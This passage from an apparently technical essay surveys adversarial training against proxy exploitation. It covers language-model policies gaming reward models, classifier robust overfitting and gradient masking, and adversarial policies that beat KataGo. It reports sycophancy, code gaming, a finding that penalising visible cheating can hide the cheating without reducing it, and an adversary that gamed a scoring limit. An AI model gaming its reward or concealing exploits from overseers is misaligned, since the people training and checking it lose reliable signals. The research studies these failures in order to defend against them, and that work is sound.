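Baldo and colleagues measured quality on benchmarks that were not part of the reward. With the reward model alone, the counselling score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the reward kept rising. With penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The reward model's score was lower with penalties than without them, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting it less. For stories, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them, so the penalties reduced the late decline but did not eliminate it.

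A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect repetition across answers. When Baldo and colleagues trained without penalties, about 60 percent of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The language model that writes the penalties can detect such repetition because it reads 32 answers together. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on whole conversations, so that the reward model could read up to three of the policy's earlier replies, but exploitation continued.

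This kind of adversary can act on an exploit only after the exploit appears in the policy's answers, and it has to recognise the exploit from the text. Penalising visible signs of cheating can also reduce the signs without reducing the cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google found this.

### Adaptation or better data?

Training a reward model on exploits as they are discovered might help because of the examples themselves or because of when they are added. To tell which, developers could give the reward model the same examples before the policy starts to train. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from the data, and there is no need to keep changing the objective during training.

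Beigi and colleagues ran a comparison that partly separates the two. They retrained the reward model in the standard way on answers their Hacker had produced, then trained a policy against that reward model without an Auditor. They also tested Adv-RM. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 |
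| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| Frozen Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers achieved almost four fifths of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and nearly two thirds of its reduction in code gaming, so better data explains most of the gain. The Hacker's answers were also more useful than those found with Adv-RM, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to biases that Adv-RM's reward models shared.

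They credit the rest of the Auditor's advantage to "continuous, real-time gating", whereas they call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. This explanation is doubtful because the Auditor was also fixed while the policy trained. This remaining advantage more likely came from the Auditor's ability to use information inside the reward model that the score leaves out. Adaptation may still have helped indirectly, since the Hacker found its exploits by competing with an Auditor that kept changing.

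The best evidence for adaptation comes from Baldo and colleagues, who tried to build their penalties permanently into the reward model. They wrote about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, each with a good reply and one that showed a habit on the list, and added them to the original reward model's 30,000 training examples. They then retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits that appeared were new. Writing penalties during training improved the results with this reward model too.

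The policy had switched from the repaired weaknesses to others, as the coding model had done after its tests were partly repaired. Training on examples of known exploits evidently didn't prevent new ones. But part of the failure may be due to how the pairs were made. Each good reply had to be among those the original reward model scored higher, so the new data could have passed on some of that model's biases. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation shrank over several rounds of plain retraining. The experiment is good evidence that one correction is not enough, but it doesn't show that corrections must come from an adversary or be made every few steps.

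Neither Cooper nor the music study shows how much it matters to keep updating the reward model or discriminator during training. Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a reward model that received no extra examples, so the effect of the examples can't be separated from the effect of their timing. In the music study, the policy trained either with a changing discriminator or with none, never with one that had been frozen. The discriminator changed only 27 times in the last 800 updates, so a frozen one might have done nearly as well, but the policy might also have learned to fool it.

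A fair test would train the same policy against three reward models that receive equal numbers of new examples. The first would get all of them before training, the second would get random samples of the policy's answers at intervals, and the third would get answers chosen by an adversary at the same intervals. Researchers would then freeze each reward model and train a new attacker against it. If the third model took no longer to exploit than the second, developers could drop the adversary and keep collecting labels on random samples.

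## Adversarial training of image classifiers and robust overfitting

According to Premise 3, a correction for one exploit also works against unseen exploits. Image classifiers allow a clean test of this because researchers can specify exactly what the adversary may change and already know what each picture shows.

Adversarial examples are inputs with small alterations that cause a classifier to make mistakes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that recognised 99.2 percent of handwritten digits. After a simple attack changed each pixel's brightness by up to 30 percent of the full range, the network recognised only 6.4 percent, although people can still read the altered digits. The network had scored well on its proxy, accuracy on ordinary pictures, without learning to recognise digits as people do.

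### The attack and the defence

Mądry and colleagues wrote the contest between classifier and attacker as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the classifier's settings, and δ is the attacker's change to the picture, chosen from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 𝒮 usually lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

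Training alternates between an inner attack and an outer update:

1. The attack starts from a random change within the limit. It calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's loss, moves every value by 2 in that direction, and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. It does this seven times. The procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).
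2. The update adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.

This adversary calculates a new attack on the current classifier for every batch of pictures, so it doesn't fall behind the way a GAN's discriminator can fall behind the generator. It also seems to search the permitted changes well. For several pictures, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were all close together. A rare change that does much more damage could still exist, but the result suggests that attacks of this kind would be unlikely to find it.

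On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training. It got 50.0 percent right under the seven-step PGD attack used in training and 45.8 percent under a 20-step version. Resisting attacks also takes a larger network. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label.

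### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers can usually continue until a network classifies almost every training picture correctly, without making it worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the classifier kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but got worse at resisting the same kind of attack on new pictures.

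They tested four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used two kinds of limit, one on the change to each colour value and the other on the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each classifier got wrong under attack, at its best point during training and at the end.

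| Dataset | Cap on each value: best | Cap on each value: final | Cap on overall size: best | Cap on overall size: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

Test error on CIFAR-10 dipped to its lowest point shortly after the 100th pass through the training data, when the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the classifier's settings. The error then rose for the rest of training. The cut can't fully explain the rise, because schedules that lowered the rate more smoothly also led to overfitting, and their best results were worse.

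The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the classifier that best resisted attacks on them. With a smaller network, this version had a test error of 46.9 percent, close to the 46.7 percent of the version with the lowest test error. None of the usual treatments for overfitting did better by itself. Test error ended at 53.0 and 55.2 percent with two penalties on large weights, 48.8 percent with part of each image hidden, and 49.1 percent with pairs of images blended.

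Stopping adversarial training at the right time reduced error about as much as several years of new methods had. Researchers had regarded TRADES as a substantial advance because it reached an error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached 43.2 percent when Rice and colleagues stopped it early, and the error of TRADES rose to 50.6 percent when they let it run to the end.

These results count against premise 3. The attack adapted at every step, the labels were reliable, and the test used the same kind of attack as training. Only the images were new, yet much of the protection did not carry over to them. The attack's success rate during training kept falling, so it gave no sign of this failure.

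### Memorised labels or easy pictures?

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributed robust overfitting to the labels. A training label assigns a picture entirely to one class. Some pictures of cats already look a little like dogs, and the worst permitted change may make them ambiguous, but training still pushes the network towards complete confidence in "cat". The network can reach that confidence by memorising the picture, which doesn't help it recognise other cats. Large networks are able to memorise in this way. When Dong and colleagues assigned labels at random, TRADES still produced a network that gave the assigned label for almost 100 percent of the attacked training pictures.

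They offered two pieces of evidence that this causes robust overfitting. First, the overfitting disappeared when the limit on changes was small, which meant fewer pictures could become ambiguous. Second, two networks trained from different random starting points had trouble with the same pictures. The rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the difficulty seems to come from the pictures.

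Their remedy penalises a network when its predictions depart from the running average of its earlier ones, which discourages it from suddenly becoming confident about a hard image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best accuracy under attack from 52.64 to 55.79 percent and cut the gap between best and final accuracy from 7.72 to 0.96 percentage points.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* by removing images from training. Removing high-loss images just before overfitting normally begins didn't prevent it, but removing low-loss images did. They argued that as a classifier becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak to make some images difficult, and continuing to fit these images causes the overfitting. Their remedy is to artificially raise the loss on easy images, which keeps them in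 the training data.

The two accounts may overlap. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from pictures whose loss had been higher earlier in training and then fell. Loss would also fall this way on a picture that the network had just memorised. But removing the hardest pictures didn't help, which counts against the simplest version of the memorisation account, in which those pictures are the main cause. Both remedies stop the network from fitting any picture too closely, so their success doesn't favour either account.

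Researchers are still studying robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks for the cause in the features a network uses for each class, and finds that overfitting is worse with larger perturbation limits. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

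A more radical proposal changes the attacker's objective. The usual attack maximises the classifier's loss, which is a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. The attacker is therefore optimising a proxy too, and it can raise the loss on an image without changing the classifier's answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, while the classifier still minimises its ordinary loss. This makes the game non-zero-sum, and robust overfitting disappeared in the experiments. If this result holds more widely, some robust overfitting came from a badly chosen objective for the attacker.

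### Beating a weak adversary

A seven-step attack makes training several times slower, so developers would prefer to use a single step. The one-step attack calculates a direction for each colour value once and moves the value by the full 8 allowed. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way got 85.18 percent of ordinary pictures right and 0.00 percent under a strong PGD attack.

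The classifier had been reasonably robust earlier in training, but it lost all its robustness within a couple of passes through the data, even though its error under the one-step attack stayed low. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in robust overfitting, the classifier fails against strong attacks even on its training pictures.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the training attacks were too uniform. If a colour value is 100, the one-step attack turns it into 92 or 108 and almost never into 97. A classifier can learn to handle the two extremes and remain vulnerable to values between them. Consistent with this, strong attacks on a collapsed classifier used more of the intermediate values than strong attacks on a healthy one did.

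Starting the one-step attack from a random change raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01 percent. Training took 12 minutes, while training with a seven-step attack took 69 minutes and reached 50.69 percent. Later work found that the random start often only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) doubled the limit to 16 and found that one-step training with a random start reached 22.24 percent, compared with 30.65 percent for a ten-step attack. It also gives a different reason why the random start helps. The resulting changes are smaller on average, and a one-step calculation is more accurate over short distances.

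Occasionally checking with a stronger attack is more dependable. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data, and stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. This produced a classifier with 38.86 percent accuracy from a run that otherwise ended at zero. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to the stronger PGD attack for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The classifier collapsed and recovered several times, and ended up robust. These results suggest that training doesn't need a strong adversary at every step, as long as a separate check shows when one is needed.

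One-step attacks can also cause label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to calculate its change to the image, so the classifier may learn to infer the label from the pattern of the change. Mądry and colleagues saw this when the limit on the change was large. Their networks did well against the one-step attack but poorly on ordinary pictures, and showed no robustness to PGD.

In all these cases the classifier improves its training score by making the adversary ineffective, which is the proxy exploitation that Tramèr and colleagues had found in one-step training. To prevent this, they took some of the training attacks from other classifiers that had already been trained. These attacks don't depend on the parameters of the classifier being trained, so it can't weaken them. However, the adversary then adapts less to that classifier, and the method's guarantee covers future attacks only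 if they are not much stronger on average than the ones in training.

### Masked gradients

An attack like PGD follows the classifier's gradients to find changes to an image that increase the loss. A classifier "masks" its gradients when they no longer lead the attacker to a successful change, even though such changes still exist. One-step adversarial training can cause masking by accident, and designers can also build it in.

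*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value before classifying the picture. Tiny changes usually don't affect the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the picture. Athalye and colleagues kept such a step when running the classifier, but calculated the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. Because the step changed the picture only slightly, this gradient was accurate enough for the attack to succeed.

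They listed several warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate, or unlimited changes still don't always succeed.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass, so it became a proxy as well. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that the checklist can't be conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

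Mądry and colleagues' method held up much better. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in it, and a classifier trained with it was 47 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 under their attacks. Training against a strong attack had made the classifier more robust, and not only to one method of attack.

### Changes that training left out

All of these results concern attacks inside the set 𝒮. An attacker who can leave 𝒮 has many more options. For example, a limit on the overall size of the change may let an attacker alter a single colour value by 128 if everything else stays the same. That is 16 times the usual cap on each value, so a classifier trained under the cap was not trained on changes that large.

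Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier also resisted many attacks that limited the overall size of the change to an image. But its accuracy fell sharply when the limit on the change to each pixel was slightly larger than the one used in training. Recent classifiers have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several kinds of limit and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between the kinds of limit.

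Changing a few pixels by a large amount can do even more damage. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked two robust ImageNet classifiers by changing at most 50 pixels per picture. On 500 pictures, the strongest version of the attack reduced their accuracies to 7.4 and 7.8 percent.

Developers could add such changes to 𝒮 and train again, as the makers of Go programs have tried to do with successive attacks. But they would have to think of the changes first, because the inner maximisation searches only within 𝒮 and so can't show that the set is too small.

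### More data and the limits of the limit

Extra data is the most reliable way to narrow the gap in performance between training pictures and new ones. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Combined with early stopping, this cut the error under attack to 40.2 percent and was the only clear improvement over early stopping alone. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

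In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 500 million samples, with about seven computer-generated images for every real one. It correctly classified 73.71 percent of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

The record is now only slightly higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public leaderboard. Their accuracy under AutoAttack averages 53.44 percent, and the best reaches 75.28 percent. The best one uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. This masks gradients, so it could raise measured accuracy just by weakening the attack. But in a check on a smaller network, *MeanSparse* also raised accuracy from 57.37 to as much as 61.52 percent under an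 attack that doesn't use gradients, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

According to Bunzel, the 98 robust classifiers were also less accurate on ordinary pictures than standard networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 percentage points. If the goal is to recognise whatever picture comes in, this loss offsets some of the gain against attackers.

More computing power is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

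The researchers then examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best classifier got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them, and the results suggested that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39 percent of these, the attack had produced a convincing image of something else. The benchmark still counted the original label as correct. Without the 727 images, the classifier's accuracy would be 79.49 percent.

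The limit of 8 is therefore a proxy too, standing in for "changes that don't alter what the picture shows". A strong attack on a robust classifier can exploit this by changing the picture's content while staying within the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this also happens during training. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a classifier to call a picture a horse after the adversary has turned it into something else, which the classifier can learn only by memorising, as Dong and colleagues suspected.

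## Self-play and the weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

The result of a game of Go matches the goal exactly, unlike a cap on pixel changes, so a wrong score can't explain a Go program's weaknesses. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives further reasons to expect success in Go: an opponent can make only legal moves, and nothing in the game forces a program to trade ordinary strength for robustness. If correcting one exploit ever protects against unseen ones, as premise 3 requires, it should do so in Go.

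### How KataGo learns from itself

KataGo, first released in 2019, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses these predictions to search possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

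KataGo trains by self-play, in which it repeats three steps:

1. It plays games against itself and picks its moves by search.
2. Training shifts the network's proposals towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. Training shifts the network's estimates towards the actual results of the games.

In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always equally strong. If a simple trick beat the program, the copy would probably find it, and the program would then learn to counter it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe this expectation and note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

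*Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave et al., 2020) had already shown that simulated humanoids trained through self-play in a two-player contest could be exploited. The attacks used adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to make one particular victim perform badly. Such an opponent can only act in the shared environment and can't tamper with the victim or its inputs. But the humanoids were worse than people at their task, and Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary in these simulations can often win by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. A far more capable system might not have had such weaknesses.

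### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run that network on any position, but the researchers didn't use its internal weights. Because the adversary started from random play, they first trained it against weak early versions of KataGo. As it started to win, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

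The first successful adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the computer rules it had trained on, and the adversary then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9 percent of games, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers patched KataGo not to pass until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

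Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and got an adversary with an unrelated strategy. This adversary also beat the unpatched program, winning 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training it took just under 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* revises this to 10 percent in its appendices, based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

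The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results are therefore non-transitive, and the adversary's wins come from a specific weakness that self-play left in KataGo, not from general skill.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off. The adversary wins as follows:

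1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround them.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, often while playing elsewhere as well.
4. KataGo leaves the ring undefended until it is too late. The adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

Amateurs can avoid this loss by capturing the small group inside the ring, which gives the stones around it more space. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

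Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken ring. The network's activity was similar on both boards up to its 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places. This suggests that a small part of the network is responsible for the error, but doesn't explain why self-play failed to correct it.

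Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a professional beat anyone.

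### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, raising its win rate to 92 percent with about 8 percent as much computation as the defence used. They give the 92 percent figure without saying how much search KataGo used, which strongly affects the win rate. The table gives results for several defended versions at stated levels of search.

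| KataGo network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Altered ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier position on the board. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that should have been lost.

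In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggested that self-play had taught the network that the shape was safe, because it nearly always was. He wrote that the shape often occurs in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and that the rule against repetition affects the best move in fewer than one position in a thousand. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

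In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the altered ring attack to the program's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the altered ring attack's from 65 to 3 percent. KataGo learned to resist the altered ring attack faster than it had the original one, possibly because some of the earlier training carried over. However, a larger share of its games started from such positions by then, which could also explain the faster learning.

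Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that makes a larger ring. They started from an existing ring adversary and needed only 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on a standard graphics processor. That is 0.7 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat, or 9 percent if the computation for the earlier adversaries is included. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the team's Go expert also tried the attack against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and won on the third attempt.

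The adversaries sometimes exploited their own training as well. To save time, the researchers stopped training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, although a Go score is exact only if the players finish the game. The adversary that later discovered the gift attack learned to prolong games until they reached this limit, where a lost position could be scored as a win. When the researchers counted these games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. It fell to zero only after they made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest ordinary defeat.

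### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a defence in which new attacks arrive automatically. They started from the undefended 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. KataGo trains against the latest adversary, which is frozen. These games make up 18 percent of the total, and the rest are ordinary self-play, so that KataGo keeps its general strength.
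2. KataGo is frozen, and the adversary trains until it wins often enough or reaches its computing budget.

With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversaries were weak players that repeated much the same trick.

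KataGo never trained against the adversary from the ninth round. That adversary won 59 percent of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took 26 percent as much computation as the final program's.

This adversary was descended from the ones KataGo had trained against. For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the ring attack and trained it against the finished program. It still learned a ring attack, but with an unusual shape. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In one game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, it spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring before KataGo made the fatal mistake.

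At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 percent of games. The win rate of another adversary, which started from the finished ring attack, fell similarly, from 91 percent at 512 visits to 5 percent at 4,096. With enough search, the defence therefore protected KataGo from most losses to new adversaries.

The ninth-round adversary won most of its games against the program at 4,096 visits, so the program is not safe at that level. Like the newcomers, that adversary had trained against no more than 512 visits, so this limit alone can't explain why the newcomers failed at higher visit counts. Longer training might have helped them, since the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked against much more search.

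The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended network from which training started won 66 percent of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits. This method of training produced a trade-off between strength and robustness, though Go may not require one.

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid this error.

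Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the program at 512 visits. A version of that adversary that was trained further won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

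The extra training for this attack took about 409 GPU-days, which is a lot given that the transformer program it targeted had trained for only 563. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much compute an attacker would need to beat a transformer trained for as long as KataGo. It is much better evidence about the cause of the weakness, because a program without a convolutional network made the same kind of blunder.

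Changing the network's architecture may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which cut an existing adversary's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But KataGo's training on hand-picked positions also worked well against an existing adversary, and new adversaries still beat KataGo.

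### The price of an attack

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat at high levels of search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days of training to reach a 97 percent win rate against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as much, and won only 59 percent of its games at the same level of search. Part of that compute went into training against intermediate versions of KataGo, so a more direct approach might have needed less.

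At low levels of search, the nine rounds added very little protection. The new adversary that started from an early version won more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program. How much a defence increases the computation needed for an attack therefore depends on how much computation the defended program can use for each move.

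Finding attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo took 282. Because each new attack took hundreds of GPU-days, KataGo could train against only nine adversaries, whereas an image classifier can train on a new attack in every batch of pictures.

### Too few kinds of opponent?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself. A program that plays only against itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions, and it won't learn to defend a ring if its opponent can't attack one. The transformer result supports this explanation by making the main alternative less likely. But the transformer program also learned by self-play, so the experiment couldn't show whether more varied opponents would have removed the weakness.

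KataGo's developer gave a similar but more detailed explanation in his comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets few examples, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, which differ in size, in whether they enclose safe space of their own, in whether the group inside can survive, and in how close the surrounding groups are to capture. Once an adversary finds one variety that works, training does little to push it toward others.

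If there were only six such differences, each with two possibilities, there would be 64 kinds of ring. Nine adversaries that each settled on one or two kinds would cover at most 18. A program that had to learn each kind separately would remain vulnerable to most of the 64, however thoroughly it had learned the others.

Tseng and colleagues write that a person who knows how to beat one of these ring attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo therefore failed both because its opponents showed it too few kinds of ring and because it learned too little from each. More varied opponents would help, but they would have to cover a great many cases unless KataGo also learned more from each one. They would also have to include attacks that don't use a ring, such as the gift attack.

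Tseng and colleagues propose developing more efficient ways to find attacks, which would let a program train against many more of them, and better training methods, which might let it generalise from fewer. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies, or using methods that have approximated an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. They tested none of these in Go. One useful experiment would be to train KataGo on many kinds of ring, leave several kinds out, and then train new adversaries to use those. If increasing the number of kinds in training did little to help KataGo resist these adversaries, variety alone would not be enough to protect it.

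KataGo has kept improving since these experiments. In April 2026, its training site added a large new network, which the site now rates as the strongest. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they reveal little about weaknesses that no KataGo network can exploit. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for a KataGo version published in May, announces experimental support for training transformers but reports no tests of robustness. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks only up to the one from May 2024, so their results don't show how well newer networks would withstand an adversary trained to beat them.

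## Why two adapting sides can go round in circles

The contest between a learner and an adversary can fail to settle, as in premise 4, even when each side controls only one number. Let x be how much longer than ideal a chatbot's answers are, with negative values for answers that are too short. Let y be the penalty for each unit of extra length, with negative values acting as a bonus. The chatbot's loss is xy. Training adjusts x to reduce the loss, and the adversary adjusts y to increase it. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where the answers have the ideal length and there is no penalty.

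Gradient training moves each number in the direction that helps its side. Raising x slightly changes the loss in proportion to y, so the chatbot moves x against y. The adversary moves y in the direction of x. If both take a step of size h at the same moment,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t$$

Squaring both and adding them gives the squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

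The terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance by a factor greater than 1, which is 1.01 when h = 0.1. After 100 steps the squared distance is about 2.70 times as large, so the distance itself has grown to about 1.64 times its starting value. The two sides have also gone round the equilibrium just over one and a half times.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With h = 0.01, the same journey takes 1,000 steps and the distance grows by about 5 percent. In continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so

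$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=-2xy+2xy=0$$

and the two sides follow the same circle forever. Taking turns doesn't help either. If the adversary responds to the chatbot's new x, the quantity x² − hxy + y² never changes, which keeps the two sides on a fixed ellipse.

If the answers start out too long, the adversary raises the penalty until they reach the ideal length. But the penalty is then at its highest, so the chatbot keeps shortening its answers. Once they are too short, the adversary lowers the penalty until it becomes a bonus, and the answers grow long again.

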